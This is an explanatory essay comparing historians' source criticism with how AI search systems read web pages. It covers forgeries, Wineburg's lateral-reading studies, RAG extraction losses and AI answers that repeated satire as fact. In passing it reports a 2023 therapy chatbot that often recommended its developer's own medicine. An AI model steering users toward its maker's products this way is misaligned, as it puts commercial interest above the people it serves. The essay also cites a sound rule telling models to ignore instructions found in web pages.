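# How AI search systems judge the genre and reliability of their sources

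## How historians judge a document, and how an AI system reads one

AI search systems find documents on the web and pass their text to a language model, which uses it to write an answer. Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and the search functions of ChatGPT and Claude all work this way. The web mixes news reports and official notices with advertisements, opinion columns, fiction, jokes, and pages published to deceive. To answer well, a system has to tell these apart and work out who made each document, when it was true, and whether its maker deserves trust.

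Historians have also long had to decide what a charter, chronicle or letter is, where it came from and how far to believe it. They call their methods for doing this source criticism. Much of the vocabulary comes from two manuals of the late nineteenth century, one German and one French. Bernheim (1903), in *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie*, first published in 1889, divides source criticism into external criticism, for deciding whether to admit a source as testimony, and internal criticism, for deciding whether the events in it took place. Langlois and Seignobos (1904), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, the English version of a Sorbonne manual of 1898, put a document's origin and transmission under external criticism, and its meaning and credibility under internal criticism.

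### Six operations

Between them the two halves contain six operations that a reader can carry out on any document, old or new:

1. Identify the genre and the intent.
2. Establish the author and the place of origin.
3. Date the text.
4. Trace what the text copies.
5. Ask whether the author could know the facts and would tell them.
6. Compare independent witnesses.

Genre is the kind of text a document is (report, satire, advertisement, fiction, opinion), and it determines how a reader should interpret its statements. A false sentence that would be an error or a lie in a report is a joke in a satire. Google's AI Overviews confused the two in 2024 when it passed on a joke from *The Onion* about eating rocks. Löhr's *Handreichung zur Quellenkritik und Quelleninterpretation*, a guide for history students at the University of Mannheim, lists the type of source first in its checklist, before author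 and date. Readers can also misjudge the genre of genuine documents. Langlois and Seignobos point out that clerks copied some moving passages in medieval papal letters and imperial charters word for word from a book of standard forms, so anyone who quotes them as the feelings of a particular pope has misread the genre.

The French manual begins its discussion of authorship by warning that people tend to believe whatever name a document bears. The forger Vrain-Lucas offered the mathematician Michel Chasles letters signed by Vercingetorix, Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were real. A signature gives only a presumption of authorship, strong for most modern documents and weak for many ancient ones. To test it, the historian first compares the document's handwriting, language, official formulas and the facts it mentions with documents of known origin. The historian then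 checks who else quotes the document and what other writers report about its author. If nobody quoted a charter attributed to the early Frankish kings before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar who ever saw it was a convicted fraud, the charter is probably modern.

Dating uses much of the same evidence. A surviving copy in eleventh-century handwriting rules out any later author. The author wrote after the latest event the text mentions, and before the next event the author would have mentioned. Forgers most often give themselves away by using words from their own time. The classic case is the Donation of Constantine, in which the fourth-century emperor appears to hand the pope authority over the western half of the empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that its Latin belonged to a later age. For instance, the text calls Roman officials "satraps", a title nobody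 used for them in Constantine's Rome. It also ranks Constantinople among the great seats of the church before the city had that standing. Historians now date the forgery to around the eighth century.

Copying matters because a borrowed statement is only as reliable as its original. Einhard, the ninth-century chronicler, took some passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and those passages are no evidence about the ninth century. Historians can detect copying from shared errors, because scribes working separately from a sound text will not all make the same mistakes in the same places. Copies that share mistakes must therefore descend from one another or from a common ancestor. Langlois and Seignobos apply similar reasoning to authors. Historical events are so complicated that two independent observers are very unlikely to describe one in the same way, let alone in the same words. A scholar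 can compare texts pair by pair and draw up their family tree. Langlois and Seignobos also praise German and English editors for printing borrowed passages in small type and original ones in large type, so that readers could see at a glance how little of a famous chronicle was its author's own.

After establishing a document's origin, the historian considers the author's knowledge and honesty. According to the manual, it makes no sense to look for a fact in the papers of someone who could not have known it. The historian asks whether the author was there, how long afterwards they wrote, for whom, and what they stood to gain. Historians usually give more weight to an admission that harms the writer's own side than to a boast.

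The last operation, comparing witnesses, depends on tracing which sources were copied from others. Langlois and Seignobos give the example of twenty manuscripts of a text, eighteen with reading A and two with reading B. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the other one, reading A has only one witness, and its majority is not evidence that it is correct. Similarly, three chroniclers who agree are a single witness if two of them copied the third. Two sources are independent if neither copies the other and they do not both copy a common original. Even experts can fail to check for this, as when examiners of the forged Hitler diaries compared the handwriting with samples from the same forger.

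Historians can also distrust sources too much. Langlois and Seignobos thought extreme distrust almost as harmful as extreme credulity. They gave the example of Hardouin, a scholar who decided that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace. Any method of judging sources has to limit false rejection, which means disbelieving a sound source, as well as the risk of being fooled by a bad one.

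### The Protocols of the Elders of Zion

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a well-documented forgery, illustrates several of these operations at once. It purports to be the record of secret meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to take over the world. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum calls it the most widely distributed antisemitic publication of modern times. A Russian official, Sergei Nilus, published it in 1905, and after an English edition appeared in 1920, serious newspapers considered its claims. The *Morning Post* ran eighteen articles on the supposed plot. According to History Today's *A Racist Forgery is Revealed*, *The Times* and the *Spectator* deplored the antisemitism in general terms and then called for an official inquiry into the alleged conspiracy.

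Some readers recognised early that the *Protocols* was a forgery. In February 1921, *The Myth of the Jewish Menace in World Affairs* (Wolf, 1921) already described it as forged. Proof came in August, partly by luck. According to *The Protocols of Zion and the roots of a racist forgery* (Lyons, 2021), a Russian landowner living in Constantinople as an exile from the Bolsheviks bought some old books from a former member of the tsar's secret police. In one of them he found passages he had read in the *Protocols*. He took the book to Philip Graves, the local correspondent of *The Times*, whose three articles on the forgery began on 16 August 1921.

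The old book was the *Dialogue in Hell between Machiavelli and Montesquieu*, which Maurice Joly, a Paris lawyer, published anonymously in Brussels (*The Times* gave the year as 1865, the Holocaust museum gives 1864). It is a satire on the French emperor Napoleon III, in which Machiavelli describes the emperor's methods of rule. The police traced Joly, and according to *The Times* a court sentenced him to fifteen months in prison. The book never mentions Jews. Whoever wrote the *Protocols* took Machiavelli's speeches and assigned them to the "Elders".

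Graves proved this by printing passages from the two books side by side. Some of the matches are hard to explain any other way. Joly's Machiavelli boasts that his press will have a hundred arms, like the god Vishnu, and in the *Protocols* the Elders' newspapers have hundreds of hands, also like Vishnu. Two authors might each imagine a plot to control the press, but they are very unlikely to both compare it to Vishnu by chance. The shared simile is evidence that the books are related, just as a shared copying mistake is evidence that manuscripts belong to the same family.

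The copying Graves found showed that the *Protocols* could not be the minutes of a real meeting, as its title claimed, because real minutes would not repeat, page after page, a decades-old pamphlet about a different government. It also showed that the text's genre had changed. Joly had written the speeches for a villain, for readers who knew they were reading satire, and the forger presented the same speeches as a sincere plan. A chapter of Hermann Goedsche's novel *Biarritz* (1868), another source for the text, went through a similar change. *The History of a Lie* (Bernstein, 1921) describes how the tale, published as fiction under an English pen name, was reworked in stages until people took it for fact.

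Close reading of the *Protocols* alone could not have produced this proof. Several readers suspected the text from its contents, but proving the case required someone who had also read an obscure second book.

The proof did not settle the matter for everyone, and the text still circulates. The Spectator (1921), which had discussed the *Protocols* at length the year before, reported within days of the proof that most of it was plagiarism. The following week it printed a reader's letter, *The "Protocols"* (1921), whose writer accepted the borrowing and found it "most interesting", but added that it "explains nothing".

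### Two experiments with readers

The psychologist Sam Wineburg studied how historians actually read documents, as opposed to the methods prescribed in manuals. In *Historical Problem Solving*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight final-year high school pupils to think aloud while they read about the Battle of Lexington, the clash on 19 April 1775 that opened the American Revolution. He deliberately chose eight written documents that contradicted one another, including eyewitness accounts, a diary, a newspaper report, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from *April Morning*, a novel by Howard Fast. At the end, each participant ranked the documents by how trustworthy they were as historical sources.

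The historians largely agreed in their rankings. In an article for the American Historical Association (1992), Wineburg gave the average correlation between them as 0.65, compared with 0.14 among the pupils. All eight historians ranked a British officer's diary first or second, and no pupil ranked it that high. In the diary, the officer admitted losing control of his troops. The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel, while three pupils put it at or near the top. One pupil said it was "just reporting the facts". But the textbook passage described the American militia standing their ground, which the first-hand accounts from both sides contradict.

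Wineburg reported in a companion paper, *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), that historians looked at who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, and pupils 31% of the time. The pupils tended to read from the first word to the last and treat the attribution as one more piece of information. One result was that a pupil who noticed while reading Fast's novel that its details would be unreliable had still included them in a picture of the battle by the last document. A historian caught himself doing the same thing. He remembered that the colonists had been drawn up in "regular order", turned back to see where he had read this, and burst out laughing, saying, "Oh, that's from Fast! Forget it!"

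Knowledge of the Revolution does not explain the gap. The pupils were strong students who had taken four years of history, and two of them did better than one of the historians on a factual quiz. The four historians who worked on other fields, such as Japan or the Middle Ages, averaged 35% on textbook questions about the period but still read in the same way as the specialists. This matters for language models, which hold more facts than any historian, because in this experiment knowing facts and checking sources were different skills. The experiment was small and covered a single event. According to Marino, writing for the Society for History Education, three later studies have repeated the ranking exercise with teachers, student teachers and pupils.

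Twenty-six years later, Wineburg returned to the question with live websites in *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017). The study observed 45 people as they judged pages and looked things up: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers from well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, and 25 first-year Stanford students. They could click on anything and search anywhere, and they explained aloud what they were doing.

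In the first task, they compared two articles on bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body, which has 64,000 members. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group with an estimated 200 to 500 members that split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The second task used an article on minimumwage.com, a site whose stated parent is a research institute. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. In the third task, people had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine schoolchildren who sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

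| Mean score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's page (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judging the Academy's page (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Finding who is behind minimumwage.com, before any prompt (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Finding and verifying who paid for the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Every fact-checker rated the Academy the more reliable of the two medical bodies. Half the historians would not choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the splinter group.

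The historians mostly stayed on the page and read it closely. Seven of the ten remarked on the references at the foot of the College's article, and several took them as a reason to trust it. Others mentioned the abstract, the logo or the doctor who had signed it. The owner of a page controls all of these and can easily add them. The references included a free online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs alongside journal papers.

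Fact-checkers spent an average of 32 seconds on the College's landing page before going elsewhere. The historians who left the page took an average of 88 seconds, and nine students never left it. Wineburg and McGrew use the term lateral reading for judging a page by leaving it to see what others say about its maker. One checker looked at the minimum wage article for six seconds, followed the "About" link to the institute, found the institute's self-description useless, and searched for its name. She passed over the first four results for an entry that described it as a front group. That entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the address and seen no sign of an institute there, and she confirmed the quotation in a radio story. She did all this in a little over two minutes and barely read the article.

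Historians already used evidence from outside the document, but in Langlois and Seignobos's method it comes second, to confirm what close analysis has found. The fact-checkers reversed the order, which makes sense when a page may not be what it appears to be and there are only a few minutes to check it. In the lawsuit task, one historian went to the primary source first, as he had been trained to do, and spent nearly three minutes on a court document that never mentions Welch. The students found Welch's name fastest, in 1 minute 42 seconds on average against 2 minutes 8 seconds for the checkers, but many took it from partisan sites and looked no further. The checkers spent the extra time reading the list of results before clicking, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint.

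Lateral reading takes some knowledge. One historian investigating minimumwage.com typed its name with a space in it and got a page of results from the organisation behind the site. The fact-checkers knew how search engines order results and roughly where many sites stand politically. The skill can be taught, at least in part. After Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added lessons on it to an online college nutrition course, students read laterally more often. The groups in the 2017 study were small, and two of the ten historians worked much as the fact-checkers did, so the averages should not be generalised to all historians. The gap on the first two tasks was still strikingly large, and skill in judging paper documents did not carry over to the web without help.

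### How a search agent reads a page

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. On its own, it answers from information stored in its parameters during training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The simplest systems do this once. A search agent is a model that runs its own searches, opens pages and decides when it has enough information to answer. These processes lose evidence of where a document came from, more at some steps than at others.

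The agent first turns the user's question into one or more short queries, which limit what the search can return. For example, if someone asks whether a higher minimum wage would raise food prices and the agent searches for those words, it will find pages on the subject but not information about who runs them. Finding that takes a separate query that includes the publisher's name.

Next comes a ranked list. Retrieval programs score each page or passage for how well it matches the query, either by the words the two have in common or by comparing vectors. In the second method a model converts the query and the passage into two long lists of numbers, **q** and **d**, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

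cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The closer the result is to 1, the closer the two texts are in meaning. The formula has no separate term for author, date or purpose, so a parody of a wage study may score as well as the study. Commercial search engines add other signals, including how many sites link to a page and which ones, and these are some evidence of its standing. But the agent usually receives only the resulting order, not the links that would show who vouches for the page. Engines also tend to filter out near-identical pages, so the agent cannot see how many copies of a text exist or which came first.

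Each item on the list has a title, an address and a snippet, which is a sentence or two that the search engine selects because it matches the query. Without the rest of the page, it is often unclear whether the author was asserting the sentence, quoting an opponent or making fun of someone. The address is still quite useful at this stage. Fact-checkers got much of their information from addresses and snippets before they clicked on anything. Likewise, a model that saw a site's name many times in training may have a fair idea of who is behind it, though it can infer very little from an unfamiliar name.

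The heaviest losses come when the agent opens a page. What arrives is HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, and much of it concerns menus, advertisements, scripts and styling. An extraction program throws that material away and keeps the block of running text that it takes to be the article. There are good reasons for this, since a model can process only so much text at once and every word costs money. But much of what tells a human reader where a page comes from sits outside the article:

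- Layout, such as the masthead, the typeface, or the tinted box that marks a passage as paid advertising. People often recognise a tabloid, a journal or a joke site before they have read a word.
- The site section. Labels such as "Opinion", "Humour" or "Partner content" commonly sit in the menu bar or in a small line above the headline.
- The date line, which may stand apart from the text in a part of the page that the program drops. Where a date does survive, it can be the date of the latest update and not of first publication.
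- Neighbouring pages. A list of other headlines down the side will show a visitor that every story on the site is absurd, or that they all sell the same product.
- The author page and the "About" page. A browser puts them one click away, and plain text may keep the author's name without the link, or neither.

Some extraction programs keep the author and date when the page's code marks them clearly. Some agents open the page in a real browser and look at an image of it, which preserves the layout but takes more computation. Publishers can also use a shared vocabulary to label an article in the code as satire, opinion or advertising, but a program that keeps only visible text discards the label. Many RAG systems then split the text into passages of a few hundred words and store them separately. A passage from the middle of an article can therefore reach the model without the headline or first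 paragraph, where satirists often reveal that they are joking.

Last, the model writes the answer. Its input now holds several passages in the same plain text, so a ministry's notice looks much like a blog post. As the model combines them, "the institute claims that prices will rise" can become "prices will rise", and a detail from one page can end up in a sentence that cites another. Similarly, the pupil who read Howard Fast remembered details after forgetting where they came from. Most systems attach links to their answers so that readers can check the sources, but readers then have to do the source criticism that the system seemed to have done already.

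A search agent can make up for some of this by searching again. It can read laterally, for example by taking a publisher's name from a page and searching for it. How much this helps depends on where the missing evidence was. The section label may be enough to identify a humour column in a real newspaper, and that label was on the page until the extraction program removed it. Better extraction would achieve little with minimumwage.com, because neither the site nor the institute behind it mentions Berman and Company, so an agent would have to look elsewhere to find the firm.

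## Three positions on who should judge the sources

Before an AI search system uses figures from minimumwage.com in an answer, someone has to find out that a public relations firm created the site. The model could do this while it searches. The people who build the system around the model could do it in advance, by choosing which publishers the model reads or telling it how much to trust them. Or the system could show its sources and leave the user to check them. Each approach has defenders, though most of them want some help from the other parties.

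### The model should judge

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, has argued that the model should do much of the work of judging sources. In 2017 he introduced SIFT, a routine for checking claims online: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context. SIFT relies on lateral reading, which people did themselves with a search engine. Caulfield now thinks a model can do much of it for them.

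Caulfield's *Look before you leap* explains how people come to misread web pages. A search for "vitamin K eczema" returns research papers, blogs, Reddit posts and shops in one list. Someone in a hurry clicks a link expecting a medical association and doesn't notice that the site sells skin cream. Caulfield calls this a problem of relevance more than of reliability, since people who type those words want different things and each link suits some of them. SIFT taught people to check a page after opening it, but with a model they can sort the pages first. They can ask for a table of opinions from reputable medical associations and eczema experts, with links, or for recent journal articles only. They can also ask whether *Clinics in Dermatology* is a respected journal. In the historian's terms, the model identifies the genre and looks into the author before the reader opens the document.

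He gives another reason in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*. Many claims now reach people with no source attached, because social platforms demote posts that contain links, newspapers charge for access, and short videos seldom name a source. Investigating whoever shared such a claim is little help, because that person only passed it on. Caulfield would rather people put the claim straight into a model and start from what others have said about it.

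Models also read more languages than any human checker. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Caulfield describes conspiracy theories that only a Turkish page had debunked. A chatbot found the page and summarised it for him. He likes that chatbots sometimes comment on where a claim comes from. When researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. Caulfield also asked a model whether the chocolate industry had paid for a study of chocolate. The model found the conflict-of-interest statement and answered no. This check is useful, but it relies on what the researchers declared about themselves.

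Caulfield does not expect an AI system's first answer to be right. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, quotes him on a photograph said to show Shirley Slade, an American pilot of the Second World War. Google's AI Mode usually handled misinformation about the photograph correctly but sometimes repeated it. Caulfield objects to calling those errors hallucinations, because the model had correctly summarised pages that were wrong rather than invented anything. He recommends making the model look again by asking a question such as "What is the evidence for and against this being a real photo?" In *SIFT for AI*, he says that Deep Background, a fact-checking prompt he wrote, runs to thousands of words. Most people will never use anything like that, and he thinks AI companies should nudge users towards asking a second question.

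A problem with the eczema table is that a reader who asks for "reputable medical associations" leaves the model to decide what "reputable" means. The model could accept the American College of Pediatricians as one unless it had learned the group's history in training or searched for it. Caulfield's case is strongest when the model does that extra search.

### What AI companies ask of their models

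OpenAI trains its models towards the Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants them to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where perspectives differ, the model should describe the significant ones, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. Users and developers can change this default. The passage contains no test for telling a reliable source from an unreliable one, so the model has to use its own.

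Some of OpenAI's worked examples come closer to source criticism. In one, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and the model should preserve the attribution by writing that there are reports of interest and that neither company has confirmed them.

A second example, about the population of Paraguay, is less convincing. OpenAI rejects an answer that gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644, because that figure is probably out of date. It approves an answer based on a web search, which gives about 6,972,807 for January 2025, an estimate by the statistics site Worldometer from United Nations data. But the newer figure is 14% higher, far more than two years of ordinary growth would explain. A historian would want to know why the count and the estimate differ so much before choosing the later one.

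The Model Spec gives more exact rules for handling instructions than for judging facts. Text from a tool, including a web page, has no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in it unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. This rule protects against pages that try to give the model orders, but the model still has to decide whether to believe a page that simply contains false statements. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises in a question.

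*How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published in June 2025 and the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, reports that human testers noticed a problem with how early agents chose sources. The agents consistently chose content farms, which are sites that turn out pages designed to rank high in search results, over more authoritative sources lower down the list, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts, and this helped. This supports Caulfield's view that a model will judge better when someone asks it to. It also suggests that, without this advice, the agents had largely accepted the search engine's order.

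Other companies divide the judging of sources differently. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to give reliable information and to note when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint. Meta mentioned safety training and filtering the data its models learn from. Microsoft said that its AI services base their responses on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. This leaves much of the judging to the search engine and the reader.

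### The system around the model should judge

The argument for judging sources outside the model is that reliability depends on a publisher's record, and a single page does not show how often the publisher has been wrong, whether it corrects mistakes, or who pays for it. A search agent also cannot visit a street address in the middle of a query, as the reporter did in the case of minimumwage.com. A ratings organisation can investigate a publisher once, at length, and apply the result to everything the publisher puts out. Because someone else keeps this record, the publisher cannot change it by rewriting its own pages to influence a model's judgment.

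Such a record can come from a company like NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of online news sources. An institution can also restrict a model to documents that its own experts have approved, or a search program can factor reliability into its ranking of pages.

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) discuss the choice in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They worked on Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, as it prepared for the August 2026 referendum on whether Iceland should resume membership talks. In their view, making a model answer from retrieved documents "moves the problem rather than removing it", because a system can cite every page accurately and still rely on bad ones. The consequences are worse for a public service than for casual search, since people expect the institution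 to stand behind its sources.

They also separate edited news outlets from blogs, opinion columns and advocacy sites. Edited outlets follow editorial standards and are supposed to cover the different sides of an issue. The others mostly exist to promote a point of view, so they are weaker evidence for a fact, though both kinds have a place in public debate.

Evrópuvefur had about 670 relevant answers written by experts and approved by editors. A model restricted to this collection uses only material the university can vouch for, and can report when the collection does not cover a question. Einarsson and colleagues consider that close to what people should want from a public service. The drawback is that the answers were written between 2011 and 2013 and nobody had updated them since, so the collection was thinnest on the debate Icelanders were having in 2026.

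A list of approved websites would cover more sources, but it gives editorial power to whoever maintains it. That is awkward for a public body and conflicts with open access to information. Einarsson and colleagues suggest that experts independent of the institution answering the questions could label sources, so that no single party has a veto. Even then, people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and it is not obvious that an AI company should decide. The Icelandic researchers want institutions to measure and disclose how trustworthy their sources are, but they leave the choice of remedy to public debate.

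Ratings can also be too coarse. The Icelandic news site Vísir is a mainstream outlet and also the country's main venue for opinion pieces by members of the public, which it prints in a separate section. A single rating for the site would cover both its news and these opinion pieces. Sorting by type of publication can be too coarse in a similar way. Evrópuvefur's instructions steered the model away from blogs, whereas Anthropic's testers counted some personal blogs among the good sources their agents had missed. Ratings also apply to one source at a time, so an answer can present only one side of a dispute even if every source it cites is acceptable.

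### The reader should judge

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, argues that readers should judge the sources themselves. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with Pierre-Louis, he discusses a false page he put on his own website naming him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Somebody who finds the page through an ordinary search sees whose site it is and thinks he may be biased. An AI answer presents the same claim as "the company speaking to you", often with a link that few people follow. The hot-dog claim is harmless, but he found the same problem with medical products and financial advice. Germain therefore recommends that people consider how much the answer matters. He expects AI to do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, but advises people to find the original source for questions about health or money.

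Wake Forest University's library guide *Evaluating Output in the AI Era* recommends that students use lateral reading to evaluate the claim itself when they cannot identify either the author's expertise or the publication's reputation. Students used to begin with those two things.

In *About Authenticity in Information Retrieval*, Potthast (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Kassel, compares a RAG system to a reference librarian. Users of a search engine have to do much of the librarian's work themselves, whereas a RAG system does that work for them and gives them a summary. This is convenient, but people no longer develop their own sense of how hard the question was or how anyone established what is valid. A citation lets them check a statement, but often doesn't show which other sources the system rejected in favour of the cited one. This is a serious gap for a historian,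 because choosing one witness over another requires a reason that others can examine.

Potthast also points out that text used to take effort to write, and that effort was some evidence of sincerity. Now that people can use a model to produce careful-looking prose with almost no effort, a text's appearance is weaker evidence. He expects diligent people to use the effort they save on searching to check whether the material is authentic.

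If AI companies advertise inside generated answers, as Potthast expects them to try, they could have a financial stake in which sources they choose. He mentions an online therapy chatbot that in 2023 frequently recommended a natural medicine made by the chatbot's developer. Readers may therefore want to see the alternatives even if the model is good at judging.

The main objection is that many readers will not judge the sources themselves. Germain says that people click on links much less than they used to and take AI answers at face value. Readers who do see the page can still misjudge it, as the Stanford students did when they preferred the splinter group of pediatricians. Potthast accepts part of this objection. He thinks it would be patronising to make systems harder to use for people's own good, and he wants them to help users deliberate and compare answers instead of steering them to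 one. Similarly, OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the model to steer users towards its own conclusions on contested questions, though OpenAI wants a clear answer on a question such as whether the Earth is flat. Somebody still has to decide which disputes are real, which involves judging sources.

### How the positions can be combined

Caulfield's own proposal gives work to both the model and the reader. His draft of SIFT for AI has four steps:

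1. Get the claim into the model.
2. Ask for the evidence.
3. Ask for better sources.
4. Open the sources and check that the model has represented them accurately.

Caulfield sums up the last step as "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM." He presents this as a draft he would like to test in classrooms. He discloses that it builds partly on work Google paid for, and denies that the money influenced his approach.

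How far the reader checks the sources depends on what is at stake. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield looks into a post accusing Bowlero, a chain of bowling centres, of driving out amateur leagues. He asks AI Mode for the evidence on both sides and learns that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can bring in about $60,000, more than a league earns the centre in a year. Many of the citations are to Reddit. He would stop there if he were only curious, but he would find out where the figure came from before sharing it. On the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed, he describes students coaching the AI towards "the sorts of sources that matter for the question".

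Einarsson and colleagues suggest involving all three parties. People would write down explicit criteria for a trustworthy source, a second model would check each cited page against them as the system answers, and an editor or the reader would see the warnings. This adds a second pass to every query, which costs money. They also discuss a control that lets readers make the judgement themselves by choosing, before they ask, which websites or kinds of source the system may use.

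Some choices still exclude others. If a system blocks a page, neither the model nor the reader can find out that the block was a mistake. If it lets everything through with a label, someone has to read the label and act on it. How much to leave to each party depends on the following questions:

- Can a model recognise satire from the text alone, or does it need a label from somebody else?
- Does a model give more weight to a speaker who is in a position to know, or mainly to text that fits the question?
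- When ten pages agree, can a system find out whether nine of them copied the tenth?
- Can it work out when a page was written and whether its statements still hold?
- When someone publishes pages for AI systems to find, who is most likely to notice?
- Do the existing tests measure how well a system judges sources, or only whether its answers are correct?
- Do answers improve when information about reliability comes from outside the model?
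- Which of the historian's six operations can a system perform by itself, and which still need a person?

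## Can a system tell satire and jokes from reports?

News satire is usually written like a news report. *Cape Breton to create new, more annoying time zone*, from the Canadian parody site The Beaverton, opens with a place name in capitals, as news agency reports do, and quotes the local mayor by name. A careful reader will notice that the mayor is speaking from a pizza restaurant and that an official calls the plan "incredibly annoying", but for other readers the clearest sign of a joke is the site's name.

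Other jokes depend on different markers, such as the date on an April Fools' story or the section heading above a humour column in a serious newspaper. Extraction programs often discard these markers because they are all outside the running text, and a copy on another site may have none of them. A page's label can also be false. Thomas Germain, for instance, added "this is not satire" to his invented hot-dog page.

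Research on satire covers three tasks that are easy to confuse. In classification, a system is given a text and asked whether it is satire. In explanation, the system has to work out what the text mocks and how the joke works. Search systems need to do the third task, discounting, when someone asks an ordinary question and a joke turns up among the results. The system has to keep the joke out of the facts without being told that satire might be present. A model could do well at classification and explanation and still fail at discounting because it doesn't check what kind of page it is reading.

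### The advice to eat rocks

In May 2024, shortly after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States, someone asked it how many rocks to eat. Gruber (2024), a technology blogger, reproduced the answer, which cited geologists at UC Berkeley and recommended eating at least one small rock a day for the vitamins and minerals. The answer added that "some say" eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine.

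The advice came from a 2021 article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. In it, a Dr. Joseph Granger suggests hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream, and the story ends with people in hospital after trying to eat boulders. The overview kept the university, the dose and the digestive benefits, but left out the parts that showed the article was a joke. Any summary of satire risks this, because the sentence that best answers the question is often the most deadpan one. The overview also added a medical objection, which made the joke look like one side of a real dispute.

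Google explained the error in *AI Overviews*, a blog post published later that month. Practically nobody had asked the question before, and very few websites discussed it seriously. Google called this a data void, a question that few or no reliable pages address. One of the few pages that addressed this one was a copy of the satire on a geological software company's website. The overview linked to that page and repeated its contents.

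ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reprinted a story from *The Onion*, with a link to the original. A note added to the page explains that the geophysicist in *The Onion*'s photograph was an adviser to the company, which had posted the article for fun. ResFrac's customers presumably got the joke, but a search system would have found advice about rocks on the site of a company with expertise in rocks. If the system gave any weight to expertise, the page would have looked more reliable. Joly's satire on Napoleon III also lost its original context when a forger turned it into the *Protocols*, though ResFrac had no wish to deceive anyone.

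Google said it made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, limits on the use of satire and humour, and restrictions on user-generated content that could give misleading advice. The last of these responded to another well-known answer, which recommended putting glue in pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. According to The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*, the tip apparently came from a Reddit comment about ten years old. The same article describes an overview that gave black as the colour of highlighter the CIA uses, repeating a 2005 *Onion* joke. Google didn't discuss the highlighters in its post, so it is unclear whether that answer also came from a copy on another site.

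*The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) cites a finding by The Verge that Google was still recommending glue after the original mistake, but now cited a Business Insider article about the episode. Journalists had repeated the advice to make fun of it, and the system treated their quotation as a recommendation. This is also a genre error, though the page was ordinary journalism.

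Limiting satire did not remove it altogether. A year later, the comedian Janel Comeau found that both Google and Meta's AI were using her Beaverton story to answer whether Cape Breton has its own time zone. According to Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025), Google's answer placed the zone 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia and 18 minutes behind Newfoundland. Meta's paraphrased the mayor's invented quotation about residents feeling ignored. Both cited Comeau's article, so a stripped copy cannot explain the failure. The answer was gone from Google two days after she posted about it.

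These cases show that the error happens, but not how often. People share the funniest answers, and Google says many of the screenshots circulating in May 2024 were fake, but it confirmed that the rocks answer was real and traced its source.

### The roundabouts of Cwmbran

A plausible joke is harder to catch than advice to eat rocks, which people can doubt without specialist knowledge. Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site in south Wales, and for some years he published a false story every April Fools' Day. His story for 1 April 2020 said that Cwmbran held the Guinness World Record for roundabouts per square kilometre (Cwmbran Life, 2020). It had 33 in 12 square kilometres, or 2.75 per square kilometre, compared with 1.46 in Milton Keynes. The arithmetic is correct and the claim is plausible. The most obvious joke in the text is a verse of rap lyrics near the end.

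News organisations soon repeated the story as fact. Hooper (2020), in *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts*, retold it the same day for UPI, an American news agency, without the lyrics. On 25 April, *The weekly weird* (2020), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, repeated almost the same words for young readers. The UPI version was dated 1 April and credited the resident's quotation to Cwmbran Life. Dawn's version had a later date and attributed the quotation only with "Dougal said", so its readers had neither of these warning signs.

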